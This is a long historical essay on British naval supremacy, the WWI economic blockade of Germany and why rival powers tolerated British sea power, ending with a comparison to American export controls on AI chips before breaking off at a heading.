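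But this argument has no obvious limit. It also justifies the next four ships if they would reduce the risk by the same amount, and the people estimating the risk were often the people asking for the ships. It also ignores how a rival might respond. In 1909 the extra ships probably provoked little response, since Germany kept to its published programme for three more years, but British officials could not have counted on that.

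The extra ships did prove useful. Three were battleships, and without them Britain would have entered the war in August 1914 with 17 dreadnought battleships instead of 20, against Germany's 13. A later government might have ordered replacements, but Britain had less time to spare than in the ironclad race.

Waiting a year to begin the four extra ships also did no harm. Asquith had warned in March 1909 against building too many ships of one type, because a better design might soon replace it. The two dreadnoughts that Britain began that July had 12-inch guns, while the four extra ships, begun in 1910, had 13.5-inch guns.

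## Economic warfare planning and the blockade of Germany

Britain's prewar dreadnoughts spent most of the First World War at anchor in the Orkney Islands, waiting for the German battle fleet to come out, while smaller and older ships stopped Germany's overseas trade. The dreadnoughts fought the German fleet in strength only once, off Jutland in 1916. Britain also ran much of the business of moving goods around the world, and some officers had hoped to use that position to win the war in months.

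### What a cargo of saltpetre needed

In 1914 Britain owned about 40 per cent of the world's merchant steam tonnage. According to a newspaper count from that August, in Papers Past's *The War. Threatened Cables*, it also had 160,000 miles of submarine telegraph cable, about 60 per cent of the world's total, while Germany had 10,000. The German figure was probably too low, since an old encyclopedia article reproduced by StudyLight reports that Germany lost about 20,000 nautical miles of cable during the war, but correcting it hardly changes the British share. By common but rougher estimates, London wrote about two-thirds of the world's marine insurance, and traders settled around 60 per cent of world trade in sterling.

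Saltpetre is a natural nitrate that was used in fertiliser and explosives. Germany had to import all of its supply from Chile, according to *Naval Blockade (of Germany)* (Kramer, 2020).

German merchants ordered goods from overseas by telegraph. If British companies refused their messages and the British navy cut Germany's own cables, they would have to send letters, which took weeks, or find someone in a neutral country to send telegrams for them.

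A seller in Chile wants his money when the ship sails, but the merchant buying the cargo wants to pay after he has sold it. A London bank solves this by accepting a bill, which commits the bank to pay a fixed sum in, say, three months. The seller can sell the bill for cash at once because investors trust the bank, and the merchant sends the money to London before the three months are up. Without access to London banks, the merchant has to pay in gold or persuade another bank to accept the bill. American national banks gained the legal right to accept such bills only in December 1913.

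He also needs a ship. If the government forbids British ships to carry goods for Germany, and German owners dare not send their ships to sea, only neutral ships remain. There were too few of those to replace the British fleet, according to a Hoover Institution review of the book discussed below. Neutral shipowners will want insurance, and London sold most of it. An owner without insurance may refuse to sail, and a bank is unlikely to lend against an uninsured cargo.

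The merchant could probably get round any one of these refusals by paying more. He would have far more trouble if they all came at once, during a financial panic, with thousands of other merchants looking for the same neutral ships.

### A plan to win quickly

In *Planning Armageddon* (2012), the historian Nicholas Lambert (not the Andrew Lambert who wrote about the ironclads) argues that the Admiralty intended to paralyse German trade and credit so fast that Germany would have to make peace. In his account, naval intelligence officers worked out the plan between 1905 and 1908. He compares it with the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's scheme for beating France in a few weeks.

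Epstein, Brobst and colleagues (2014), in *Roundtable Review*, set out his evidence, mostly with approval. The financial panic of 1907 suggested that world trade was fragile. In 1908 an Admiralty memorandum predicted that economic pressure would bring Germany "unemployment, distress, &c., and eventually bankruptcy". In 1912 a committee under Lord Desart took a similar view, and that December the Committee of Imperial Defence, where ministers and officers discussed war plans, accepted its main recommendation. Asquith, the prime minister, drafted the resolution himself. The government authorised the Admiralty in advance to start some of the measures as soon as war began.

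Withholding British ships, credit and insurance had a practical advantage over an ordinary blockade, because Britain would have fewer neutral ships to search and fewer legal limits to worry about. An ordinary blockade depended on knowing who owned each cargo and where it was going. By 1914 a trader could sell a cargo by telegraph while it was at sea, so the papers on board might be poor evidence of either. Admiral Fisher was not worried about the legal limits, and wrote that when war came "we shall do just as we jolly well like".

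Britain began to apply the plan in August 1914 and, in Lambert's account, drew back within weeks. British shippers, bankers and exporters were losing business, and the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for commerce, took their side. London's merchant banks were also in danger because foreign customers could no longer send the money to cover their bills, so the government had to support the market with guarantees.

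The neutral countries complained loudly, above all the United States. Southern farmers had borrowed to grow cotton that they could not ship to Europe, and congressional elections were due in November. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo feared that the country would default on its foreign debts. American companies began buying German ships stranded in American ports, which would have replaced some of the ships that Britain was withholding. Britain backed away from seizing the purchased ships. In October it again let most goods through to neutral ports, and many went on to Germany.

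Stout (2013) concludes in *Suicide is not a war-winning strategy* that an economic weapon like Britain's deters its owner from using it even if the enemy does not retaliate. Events in autumn 1914 partly support this conclusion. But the outbreak of war would have hurt trade whatever Britain did. Stock exchanges closed and German buyers disappeared within days, so the harm that the cotton crisis did to neutrals cannot all be attributed to the British plan.

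### The dispute over the evidence

Kramer calls the evidence for a fast-acting plan sparse. He quotes a British memorandum of 1905, according to which a blockade would eventually do Germany considerable damage, but "the effect would take time to produce". Harrison (2023), in *Economic Warfare*, also thinks that British planners expected to wear Germany down gradually, relying heavily on the French and Russian armies.

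John Coogan, who had written in *The End of Neutrality* that President Wilson favoured Britain, argues at length in *The Short-War Illusion Resurrected* (2015) that faults of evidence and method make Lambert's thesis untenable. Kramer agrees, and adds that by stopping in early 1916 Lambert left out the years when the blockade had most of its effect.

Lambert's replies in *Roundtable Review* date from the year before that article, so they deal mainly with Coogan's earlier book. He denies that Wilson sacrificed American interests out of sympathy for Britain. In his view, Wilson understood the economic stakes well, and the Wilson government pressed so hard for American trade that Britain had to give up its plan. Lambert explains that his book stops at February 1916 because conscription and a new Ministry of Blockade had by then in effect begun a different war, and because the later years would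 have needed an enormous amount of research. These are fair reasons to stop there, but the book therefore cannot show how well economic pressure worked over the whole war.

Lambert's view of Wilson in 1914 is more convincing than Coogan's, because Britain did retreat. Coogan's view fits 1915 better, because Wilson protested against a much tighter blockade that year but did nothing to break it. Lambert thinks Wilson was about to take a firmer line when a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* that May.

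The decision of December 1912 is good evidence that ministers were willing to use economic pressure, but weaker evidence that they expected it to bring a quick victory. When war came, they sent four army divisions to France, and they had not settled basic questions such as how to treat neutral trade. Britain never carried out the full plan, so nobody can know whether it would have worked. But Britain gave it up within three months under pressure from its own merchants and one large neutral country, which shows a serious weakness in the plan whatever it might have done to Germany.

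### Cutting cables and stopping ships

The Committee of Imperial Defence approved an attack on German cables in 1912, according to the Maritime Foundation's *The security of subsea cables*. A British cable ship carried out the attack on 5 August 1914, the day after Britain declared war, lifting and cutting five German cables that ran down the Channel. Most accounts name the ship as the *Alert*, though one published by the US Department of Defense names it as the *Telconia*. Germany could not easily have done the same to Britain. The Museum of the History of Science calculates that an enemy would have had to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, and British companies owned most of the equipment for cutting and repairing them.

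Owning the cable network also let Britain read other people's messages. The BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One* describes censors taking up posts at cable stations from Cornwall to Hong Kong as the war began. In January 1917 British codebreakers intercepted a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The telegram had travelled on an American diplomatic line that passed through Britain, and reading it helped Britain far more than blocking it could have.

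Mines, torpedoes and submarines had made it too dangerous for warships to wait outside German ports, so the Admiralty decided before the war on a distant blockade. A patrol at Dover closed the Channel. The Tenth Cruiser Squadron, which grew from eight ships to about forty, watched the waters between Scotland, Norway and Iceland. German merchant shipping disappeared from the oceans within a week. According to Kramer, the Allies captured 245 ships, 1,059 were stuck in neutral ports, and 221 could sail only in the Baltic.

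The northern patrol often sent the neutral ships it met to Kirkwall, in Orkney. Officials there telegraphed details of each ship's cargo, owner and buyer to London, where a committee decided whether to release the ship, unload part of the cargo, or send ship and cargo to a prize court. The committee relied on a large network of informants and clerks, who copied ships' papers and watched banks, insurers and merchants in the United States and other neutral countries. The navy could not have searched every ship, so it needed this information to choose which ones to stop.

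The list of forbidden goods grew in stages. In August 1914 absolute contraband was mostly arms and military equipment, and Britain could seize food only if it was meant for the German forces. The December list added more materials for explosives. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone and began sinking merchant ships without warning. Britain and France replied in March by stopping all goods going to or coming from Germany, setting aside most of the limits they had accepted in Paris and London. At first the British government avoided the word "blockade", because a legal blockade required warships off the enemy's ports.

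### Closing the neutral routes

German planners had expected Germany to trade through its neighbours. In 1911, according to Harrison, the army changed its plan for invading France so that it would not have to cross the Netherlands, which left a neutral country between Germany and the North Sea. Trading through neighbours worked well for the first two years of the war. In the first year, New York's exports to Germany fell from $90.7 million to $5.8 million, while its exports to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose by almost the same amount, from $20 million to $104 million.

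At a conference in Paris in June 1915, France proposed that the Allies limit each neutral country's imports to their pre-war level, on the assumption that anything above that was going on to Germany. Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands made similar agreements. But Stout points out that nobody had good figures for how much steel or rubber these countries normally used.

Even with better figures, rationing would not have stopped neutrals from selling their own food to Germany and replacing it with imports. A Dutch farmer could sell butter and pork to Germany while Dutch shops sold imported food, none of which crossed the German border. In the first half of 1916 Germany got five million gold marks' worth of food a day from the Netherlands, perhaps 28.5 per cent of its imports by value. Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, admitted in a secret meeting that Germany would have lost the war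 early that year without supplies from the neutrals.

Britain could not just order the Dutch to stop selling to Germany, because it wanted some of their exports for itself and worried that the Netherlands or Sweden might join Germany if it pushed too hard. Boarding parties had orders to be courteous. Neutral countries wanted British coal, which gave Britain something to bargain with, and by the autumn of 1916 it had persuaded the Dutch to limit their sales to Germany.

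Britain also blacklisted firms it suspected of trading with the enemy, including more than eighty American ones in July 1916, which infuriated Wilson. British banks, shipowners and insurers could not deal with firms on the list. Britain was again withholding its services, as Lambert thinks the Admiralty had wanted to do in 1914, but now it targeted particular companies and left the rest of world trade alone. This did much less damage to Britain and most neutrals, so the government could sustain the policy.

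### Submarines in reply

In January 1917, Admiral Beatty, who had recently taken command of the dreadnoughts in Orkney, thought that "the real crux lies in whether we blockade the enemy to his knees" or the enemy did the same to Britain (quoted in Herwig, *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*).

Germany's submarine campaign of 1915 killed 1,198 people on the *Lusitania*, 128 of them American. Germany suspended the campaign around the British Isles that September because it feared war with the United States. In December 1916 the German naval staff argued for trying again. It calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would frighten away two-fifths of neutral ships and force Britain to make peace after five months.

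German officials accurately forecast how much shipping their submarines would sink, but they misjudged how Britain would respond. From February to May 1917 submarines sank an average of about 630,000 tons a month, and the head of the Royal Navy, Admiral Jellicoe, warned the war cabinet of disaster. Merchant ships then began to sail in convoys with warship escorts, and 99 per cent of them arrived safely. Britain also rationed food and ploughed up more land for grain and potatoes. The officials had treated Britain's food supply as fixed, much as the Russian banker Ivan Bloch had when he predicted in 1899 that the country would run out of food after three months of war.

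Germany's new submarine campaign helped to bring the United States into the war in April 1917. A British patrol could send a neutral ship to port and argue about compensation later, but a submarine had no crew to spare for a captured ship and usually sank it. The German blockade therefore killed Americans, while the British one lost them money. From July the United States stopped nearly all exports to the Netherlands, and in 1918 Dutch food exports to Germany fell to nothing. The American embargo did most to close the route through neutral countries to Germany that American pressure had reopened in 1914.

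### What Germany lost and what it replaced

Kramer gives German trade for each year at constant prices, which removes the effect of wartime inflation. The percentages below follow from his figures.

| Year | Imports (billion marks) | Imports as % of 1913 | Exports (billion marks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 10.8 | 100 | 10.1 |
| 1914 | 8.5 | 79 | 7.5 |
| 1915 | 5.9 | 55 | 2.5 |
| 1916 | 6.4 | 59 | 2.9 |
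| 1917 | 4.2 | 39 | 2.0 |
| 1918 | 4.2 | 39 | 2.8 |

Germany's imports fell sharply in 1915 but rose slightly in 1916, although Britain and France had by then banned all German trade by sea. They did not fall sharply again until 1917, the third full year of the war. Kramer also cites an estimate that imports in 1918 were only a fifth of their pre-war volume, and suggests that rising prices explain why this differs from the figures in his table. But those figures already allow for prices, so the two estimates conflict. Harrison uses 40 per cent for 1917, in line with the table.

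The blockade caused only part of the fall. More than half of Germany's pre-war exports had gone to countries that it was fighting by 1917, and without those exports it struggled to pay for imports. Kramer goes further and argues that Germany's decision to fight its main suppliers, rather than the blockade, reduced its food imports. This is too strong, at least for wheat. The United States supplied about 40 per cent of Germany's imported wheat in 1913 and stayed neutral until April 1917, so until then American wheat had to be stopped at sea.

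The Allies cut Germany off almost completely from Chilean saltpetre, but this did less damage than British planners might have hoped. The chemist Fritz Haber had recently found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and the state guaranteed high profits to the company that produced it. Ammonia output rose from the equivalent of 6,000 tons of nitrogen a year to 200,000. By the end of 1915 German industry was supplying 90 per cent of the nitrogen needed for explosives and 70 per cent of what farms needed.

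Germany also coped by taking coal, iron and machinery from Belgium and northern France, and by using wood fibre in place of some of its cotton. In 1918 it still had enough copper and similar metals to make munitions for at least another year. Harrison argues that Germany could cope because nearly every material has some uses that people can give up, so losing a supposedly essential import always does less harm than first expected.

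Oil and rubber were harder to replace. By October 1918 the German army was short of fuel for its lorries, and one of its commanders, Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, warned that the air force would be grounded within two months if Romanian petrol stopped coming. By then the Allies were already defeating the German army in France. Kramer concludes that the Allies won on the battlefield, and that shortages of industrial materials helped them more than shortages of food did. This fits Harrison's argument that a blockade and an army each do more damage when the enemy has to deal with both.

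### Hunger

Harrison estimates that Germany's food supply fell from 90.4 trillion calories in 1913 to 50.6 trillion in 1917. Lower imports account for 10.8 trillion, or 27 per cent, of the loss, and lower domestic production for the rest. The army had taken two-thirds of male farm workers and many of the horses. The government set maximum prices for food, so farmers kept it or sold it illegally, and people in the cities went hungry while those in the countryside ate fairly well. In the winter of 1916 to 1917, many townspeople lived largely on turnips.

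These proportions understate the effect of the blockade, because a country that loses part of its harvest in peacetime can buy more food abroad, to the extent it can afford to, while the blockade prevented Germany from doing so. Harrison's estimate is also rough, because he assumes that food imports fell by the same percentage as all imports.

In a December 1918 memorandum, the German health office claimed that the blockade had killed 762,796 civilians. A 1921 propaganda film, *The Effects of the Starvation Blockade on Public Health*, which German History in Documents and Images reprints, used statistics from that memorandum. Britain's official history also put the number above 750,000, according to Cundy (2015). Kramer reports a range from 478,500 (the historian Jay Winter's estimate) to 800,000, and the range in *Starving Them Out* (Dublin Review of Books, 2018) starts at 400,000.

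The exact figure from 1918 is misleading. Nobody could count deaths from the blockade directly, so the estimates compare wartime deaths with those expected in peacetime. They include deaths caused by failures in German farming and rationing as well as deaths from a lack of imports. Kramer thinks domestic causes probably reduced the food supply more than the Allies did. Russia, a large exporter of grain before the war, also had severe shortages in its cities by 1916. Even so, the Allies set out to keep food from Germany and knew that civilians would suffer first, since the German army fed its soldiers before anyone else.

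The Allies continued the blockade after the armistice of November 1918 to stop Germany from resuming the war. They began to let food in from March 1919, partly because the German government warned of a communist revolution, and lifted the blockade fully in July, after Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles. Working-class families in German cities went hungry for many of those months. Kramer dismisses the charge that the Allies were starving children out of spite, and points out that the German army was holding one and a half million tons of food. But by the spring of 1919 Germany could not have resumed a major war, so the military reason for keeping food out had become weak.

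The Nazi government later studied the blockade and tried to make Germany self-sufficient before its next war by producing synthetic oil and rubber. It could not make the country self-sufficient in food. In 1939, as Harrison recounts, Hitler said he needed Ukraine "so that no one is able to starve us again".

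## Why rivals tolerated British supremacy

In January 1907 Eyre Crowe, an official at the British Foreign Office, wrote in a memorandum on Germany that the strongest sea power is in effect the neighbour of every country with a coast. He thought other states would naturally fear such a power and combine against it. Britain had been the strongest sea power for ninety years without facing such a coalition, which Crowe attributed to its support for free trade and for the independence of other nations. His explanation was flattering to Britain, and governments in China and Egypt might have disputed it.

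Other states had enough ships to roughly match Britain if they combined. In 1890 France, Russia and Germany together had 689,000 tons of warships to Britain's 679,000. In 1897 they had 66 battleships to Britain's 62, and at the start of 1905 they had about 1.61 million tons of warships to Britain's 1.70 million. Three navies with different guns, signals and home ports would have fought less well than one, and Britain would have tried to fight them separately. But the totals are close enough that a shortage of ships cannot explain why the three never allied against Britain.

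### Five explanations

One explanation is that a navy could not conquer a great power. The best evidence for this is the Danish war of 1864, when Prussia and Austria ignored British warnings and took Schleswig and Holstein while the world's strongest navy remained in home waters. The explanation is hardest to square with the blockade of Germany in the First World War. German imports fell to about two-fifths of their pre-war level and townspeople went hungry, although no Allied army had reached the Rhine. German officials had feared for their trade since at least 1900, so they did not think Britain's inability to invade made them safe. But the blockade took four years, and large armies were fighting Germany at the same time. A government in 1890 could reasonably think that a neighbour's army might endanger it within weeks, whereas the British fleet would do so only in a long war.

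Other countries also gained from open seas. Exmouth's attack on Algiers in 1816, for example, mainly helped other countries' sailors. Yet Germany, whose overseas trade grew up on sea lanes that Britain policed, built the fleet that worried Britain most. Germany benefited from those sea lanes whether it built battleships or not, so the benefit gave it no reason to hold back. Safe sea lanes gave other states a reason not to want the Royal Navy to disappear, but Britain could not use them to reward good behaviour. It could have withheld its charts, ports and credit, but in peacetime it rarely did.

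The cost of matching the British fleet explains much of why France tolerated British supremacy in the 1860s, when Napoleon III ran short of money and yards after ordering ten ironclads at once. Cost explains the 1890s poorly, because France and Russia together added 32 battleships to their 22 between 1883 and 1897, while Britain added 24. The high fixed costs central to Koyama and colleagues' model could keep a newcomer out, but France and Russia had already paid for their dockyards and gun foundries. They could have pooled their fleets with Germany's at little extra cost if the three governments had trusted one another.

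Britain's rivals did not unite against it, and geography was a large part of the reason. Paine (2025) observes in *By Land or by Sea* that most countries have several neighbours on land, which have historically been their main enemies. The best evidence from the British century comes from the winter of 1899 to 1900, when the Boer War had made Britain unpopular across Europe and tied down much of its army. Russia proposed joining France and Germany in pressing Britain to make peace. Germany replied that the three should first guarantee one another's territory in Europe. This would have required France to accept the loss of Alsace and Lorraine, which Germany had taken in 1871, and the plan came to nothing.

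The Franco-Russian alliance was also aimed at Germany at first. In the military convention of 1892, France promised to put 1.3 million men into the field against Germany, and Russia promised 700,000 to 800,000. In 1900 the two general staffs discussed a war with Britain, in which Russia would threaten India and France would gather troops on the Channel coast. This was probably the nearest that great powers came to a coalition against Britain between 1815 and 1914. It did not last, because France settled its quarrels with Britain in 1904.

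Fear of neighbours explains the behaviour of the United States less well than that of any other rival. No country on its borders could threaten it, so it was freer than any European state to seek allies against Britain, but it never did. This was partly because Americans had long avoided alliances with anyone, but Britain's willingness to make concessions mattered more. Britain dropped its claim to board American ships, accepted arbitration over Venezuela and agreed to an American canal.

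Concessions on the rights of neutrals may also have helped Britain avoid opposition. Before 1815, coalitions formed against Britain at sea when it was searching neutral ships. In 1800, a league of northern neutrals planned to escort its merchant ships with joint squadrons of several ships of the line and to have another 10 to 15 cruise in the North Sea, according to CIMSEC, a website on maritime security. In 1856 Britain gave up its claim to enemy goods on neutral ships. No similar league formed afterwards, but Britain also fought no great naval war that might have provoked one.

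The Fashoda crisis of 1898 fits this explanation poorly. France cared a great deal about the upper Nile, but Britain conceded nothing and France withdrew. In 1904 French ministers made an agreement with Britain that recognised its position in Egypt, rather than seeking partners for revenge. Britain gave way mostly to states that could have done it serious harm if it refused, and during the crisis France was too worried about Germany to be one of them.

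Fear of land neighbours therefore best explains why the continental powers formed no coalition, especially since Britain had no large army to threaten them. British concessions best explain American behaviour. Cost explains why individual rivals fell behind, but not why they did not unite against Britain. The gains from open seas are the hardest to weigh, because every trading country shared them and they did not stop any of the large naval building programmes.

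### Five centuries of alliances

British history alone cannot show whether rivals would have tolerated other sea powers. Levy and Thompson looked for a general pattern because many scholars were puzzled that no coalition had formed against the United States after the Cold War. They thought the puzzle came from applying a theory about Europe to the whole world. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007), an earlier conference paper, summarises their finding that, on land, great powers regularly combined against a state that came close to dominating Europe, but not against a leader with a smaller advantage. At sea, great powers did not combine even against a state whose lead was comparable to those that had provoked coalitions on land.

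Levy and Thompson measured naval strength using counts of major warships since the 1490s, which Thompson had compiled with the political scientist George Modelski. The counts give each great power's share of the total, so sea power is concentrated when one navy has a large share. They compared the alliances that great powers made against the leading sea power with those they made alongside it. As sea power became more concentrated, opposing coalitions became rarer and smaller, and alliances with the leader were more frequent and larger than alliances against it. If states treated a dominant navy as they treated a dominant army, both results should have been the opposite.

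*Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010), a blog post that reprints several paragraphs of their article, explains the reasoning behind the test. A large army can occupy a country and depose its government, whereas other states may resent a sea power's control of markets without fearing for their survival. States might ally with the leading power to get help against a neighbour, to benefit from its trade, or to share the spoils of a war they expect it to win. Japan's alliance with Britain fits the first motive in 1902, when Japan feared Russia, and the third in 1914, when it took Qingdao from Germany.

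Levy and Thompson also quote the English writer Norman Angell, who argued in 1915 that the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism", because only militarism encroached on freedom. The alliance record is better evidence than Angell's claim, since he was writing while Britain was at war with Germany, and one neutral country had just spent a year complaining about British controls on its trade.

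The pattern may also reflect timing, because sea power tends to be most concentrated just after a great war that the leading navy has helped to win. In 1815 Britain's recent allies included Austria, Prussia and Russia, and its main enemy, France, had just lost. We should expect few hostile coalitions in such years even if every state feared the dominant navy. Timing may not explain the whole result, since the continental powers also failed to combine in the 1890s, but it makes the link between concentration and toleration less certain.

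### Blagden's objections

David Blagden, a British political scientist, challenged the article in the same journal in 2011. He argued that being an island might explain the result better than being a sea power. Britain was hard to invade and had no land border from which to invade others, so its neighbours might have left it alone even with a smaller navy.

*The Influence of Seapower on Politics* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2020) describes a similar argument by the American political scientist John Mearsheimer. He thinks landing an army on a defended coast is so difficult that it limits what the leading sea power can do, and that states separated by water therefore fear each other less. On this view, other powers tolerated Britain because it could not easily invade them, whatever they thought of its trade policy.

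The Dutch Republic offers a rough test, because it was the leading sea power for much of the seventeenth century but was not an island. In 1672 France and England attacked it together. The Dutch navy held off their fleets, but a French army overran much of the country within weeks. Spain and the Austrian emperor then joined the Dutch against France. Levy and Thompson could reasonably point to these allies, and their theory also predicts that sea powers will quarrel with one another, as England and the Dutch did. But the French invasion shows how much of Britain's security came from the Channel. The objection still stands, because only a few states have led the world at sea, and Britain and the United States both had water between them and other great powers, so nobody can separate the effect of sea power from the effect of geography with much confidence.

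Blagden also pointed out that some navies can put an army ashore. Britain and France did so in the Crimea, where they took Sevastopol from Russia after a siege of nearly a year. Levy and Thompson's answer is that sea powers have smaller armies and less interest in conquest. This is a good answer for the great powers of the nineteenth century, since the British army in the Crimea was smaller than the French one and neither government intended to keep Sevastopol. But it is a poor answer for weaker states such as Egypt, where the bombardment of Alexandria in 1882 led to a British occupation that lasted for decades.

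His complaint that the study leaves out arms building is harder to answer. Levy and Thompson write that states may respond to a dominant land power with alliances, arms, or both, but their main result concerns alliances. Tirpitz built a fleet against Britain for fifteen years without finding a naval ally, and a count of coalitions would include almost none of that effort. A state may also arm because it cannot find an ally. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about how often states combined against a leading navy than about how often they tried to check it.

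The study also leaves out cheap sea denial. A state that relies on torpedo boats, mines and submarines does not need to defeat the leading navy at sea and may not need an ally at all. Such weapons eventually forced Britain to give up close blockade. This objection applies to the later part of the period of British supremacy. It matters less before about 1870, when a country without a battle fleet had to rely mainly on forts to keep a hostile fleet away.

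Levy and Thompson's finding about alliances holds despite these objections, and the British case is consistent with it. Their explanation is less certain, because there is more than one reason why few coalitions would have formed against an island with a small army.

### Influence and quarrels

Gartzke and Lindsay studied how navies affect the risk of conflict, using Crisher and Souva's tonnage figures for 1865 to 2011. They compared pairs of states year by year and recorded which state started each military dispute. These include threats and shows of force, so anchoring a squadron off a port to back up a demand can count. They controlled for total military spending to see what happens when a state puts an unusually large part of its effort into ships.

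States with disproportionately large navies had their disputes farther from home. They also received diplomatic recognition from slightly more governments, which Gartzke and Lindsay treat as a rough sign of influence. But these states were involved in more disputes, whereas supporters of large navies usually expect such navies to keep the peace. Countries with long coasts were also more likely to recognise other states, but this did not depend significantly on the size of the other state's navy, so it is weak evidence that they were responding to naval power.

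They explain the extra disputes by comparing a battleship's gun turret set in concrete on land with the same turret on a ship. Everyone can see which area the turret on land covers, and nobody can doubt that it will be there tomorrow. On a ship, it can threaten thousands of places, but only one at a time, and the ship can leave. A government with a navy is therefore tempted to interfere in places it cares little about, and its opponents are tempted to gamble that it will go away. They quote Francis Bacon's early seventeenth-century remark that whoever commands the sea "may take as much and as little of the war as he will".

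This freedom made Britain an unreliable protector, as Denmark learned in 1864. Palmerston could hint at intervention and then decide against it without risking British soldiers, and the Prussians judged correctly that he might. But the same freedom probably made Britain easier for other great powers to live with, because a fleet that might not come was less alarming to Berlin than a French army on the Rhine would have been.

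The results for different types of ship also fit Britain fairly well. Battleships were associated with more disputes, disputes closer to home, and less diplomatic recognition for their tonnage. Britain used gunboats and cruisers for most of its work on distant coasts and kept its best battleships in European waters. Gartzke and Lindsay warn in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, that the US Navy cannot serve deterrence, worldwide presence and combat equally well. Britain faced the same choice in 1904, when it closed distant stations and gathered its battleships nearer home.

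It is harder to be sure that navies caused the disputes. A government that expects trouble overseas will build ships, and one with merchants and investments worldwide will have both a navy and more quarrels. Gartzke and Lindsay reply that expecting trouble does not explain why other states are also more willing to challenge a naval power. This is only a partial answer, because a state with interests in many places gives others more to challenge. Their data also combine Victorian gunboats with modern aircraft carriers and include all states with large navies, not only the leading one.

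Still, their findings are compatible with Levy and Thompson's, because great powers might rarely join forces against the leading navy even while that navy has frequent small confrontations with other countries. Britain's record between 1815 and 1914 looks much like this.

### How far they tolerated it

The table lists the main occasions when a great power objected to British naval strength or refused to be governed by it.

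| Years | Who | What they did | What Britain did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1841–62 | France and the United States | Resisted British searches for slaves | Gave way |
| 1858–65 | France | Built ironclads | Built more |
| 1864 | Prussia and Austria | Fought Denmark despite British warnings | Stayed neutral |
| 1889–1904 | France and Russia | Became allies and built battleships | Built more, then settled with France |
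| 1895–1901 | United States | Demanded arbitration in Venezuela and control of a canal | Conceded both |
| 1898–1912 | Germany | Built a battle fleet | Built more and brought ships home |
| 1914 | United States | Objected to British economic warfare | Relaxed it for a time |

Britain gave way or stood aside in four of these seven episodes and outbuilt its rivals in the other three. The great powers tolerated British supremacy in the sense that they never formed a lasting coalition to break the Royal Navy. But France, Russia and Germany spent heavily for decades on ships meant partly or mainly for use against Britain, and their governments would have welcomed a weaker British navy if it did not help a neighbour.

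Britain kept changing the terms of its supremacy to suit the strongest objectors, so the word "tolerated" is also misleading if it suggests that rivals had agreed to a particular arrangement. American governments accepted British supremacy most easily while Britain was removing its ships from American waters. Germany wanted concessions too, but the one it valued most, British neutrality in a European war, would have endangered Britain.

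Weaker states had no such bargaining power, and Levy and Thompson's study covers great powers, so it can't show whether weaker states tolerated British supremacy. China and the Gulf rulers signed treaties, and Brazil passed a new law against the slave trade, after British warships had attacked their forts or ships. Great powers spoke up for Greece in 1850, but it still had to accept Palmerston's terms. Some of the concessions that kept stronger countries friendly harmed weaker ones, including Korea after Britain's alliance with Japan. The panel that met to settle Venezuela's border had two British arbitrators, two Americans and a Russian, but no Venezuelan.

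## American control of AI chips compared with British control of the sea

Since October 2022 the United States has used export rules to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. These chips supply most of the processing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. American companies design most of the chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make the main parts, partly with Dutch machines. The Royal Navy belonged to the British state and took its orders from the Admiralty, whereas the United States has to control chips through private companies and foreign governments.

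### From design to data centre

Nvidia, in California, designs most AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, builds up the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon. It prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep it working. Thousands of finished chips go into a data centre, whose owner uses them or rents them out over the internet.

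The shares in this table, except memory's, are 2025 estimates from *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay by the AI policy think tank IAPS.

| Step | Leader | Country | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia | United States | 80–95% |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | about 90% |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | 100% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | nearly all |
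| AI supercomputing capacity | several companies | United States | about 75% (China 15%) |

The United States leads at both ends of the AI chip supply chain but not in the middle, where TSMC makes the chips and ASML makes the lithography machines. Its hold over the middle depends on less famous products. TSMC needs American design software and American machines for etching and inspecting chips, and ASML gets the light source for its EUV machines from a subsidiary in San Diego. Britain's lead at sea also rested on ordinary things, such as Welsh coal and dry docks, though none was as hard to replace as an EUV machine.

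### How the rules reach foreign companies

The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. If a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver the chip because the factory uses American machines. The licence is required even though the chip will never enter the United States. If TSMC ignored the rule, it could lose the machines, spare parts and software it depends on. The rule still applies after a factory in another country has built the chip into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

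The Biden administration first restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with chips that fell just below the limits. A year later the administration tightened the limits to cover those chips, and extended the rules to the Middle East and to Chinese companies' operations abroad, as Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* recounts. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

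President Trump also reopened part of the Chinese market. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is now two generations behind its best chip. From January 2026 officials reviewed each application individually instead of refusing by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought, independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the country. By the end of May the government had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies.

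Even after the United States approved their sale, Nvidia's chips did not always reach mainland China. The Chinese government wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips of this generation in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

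### Chips for rent

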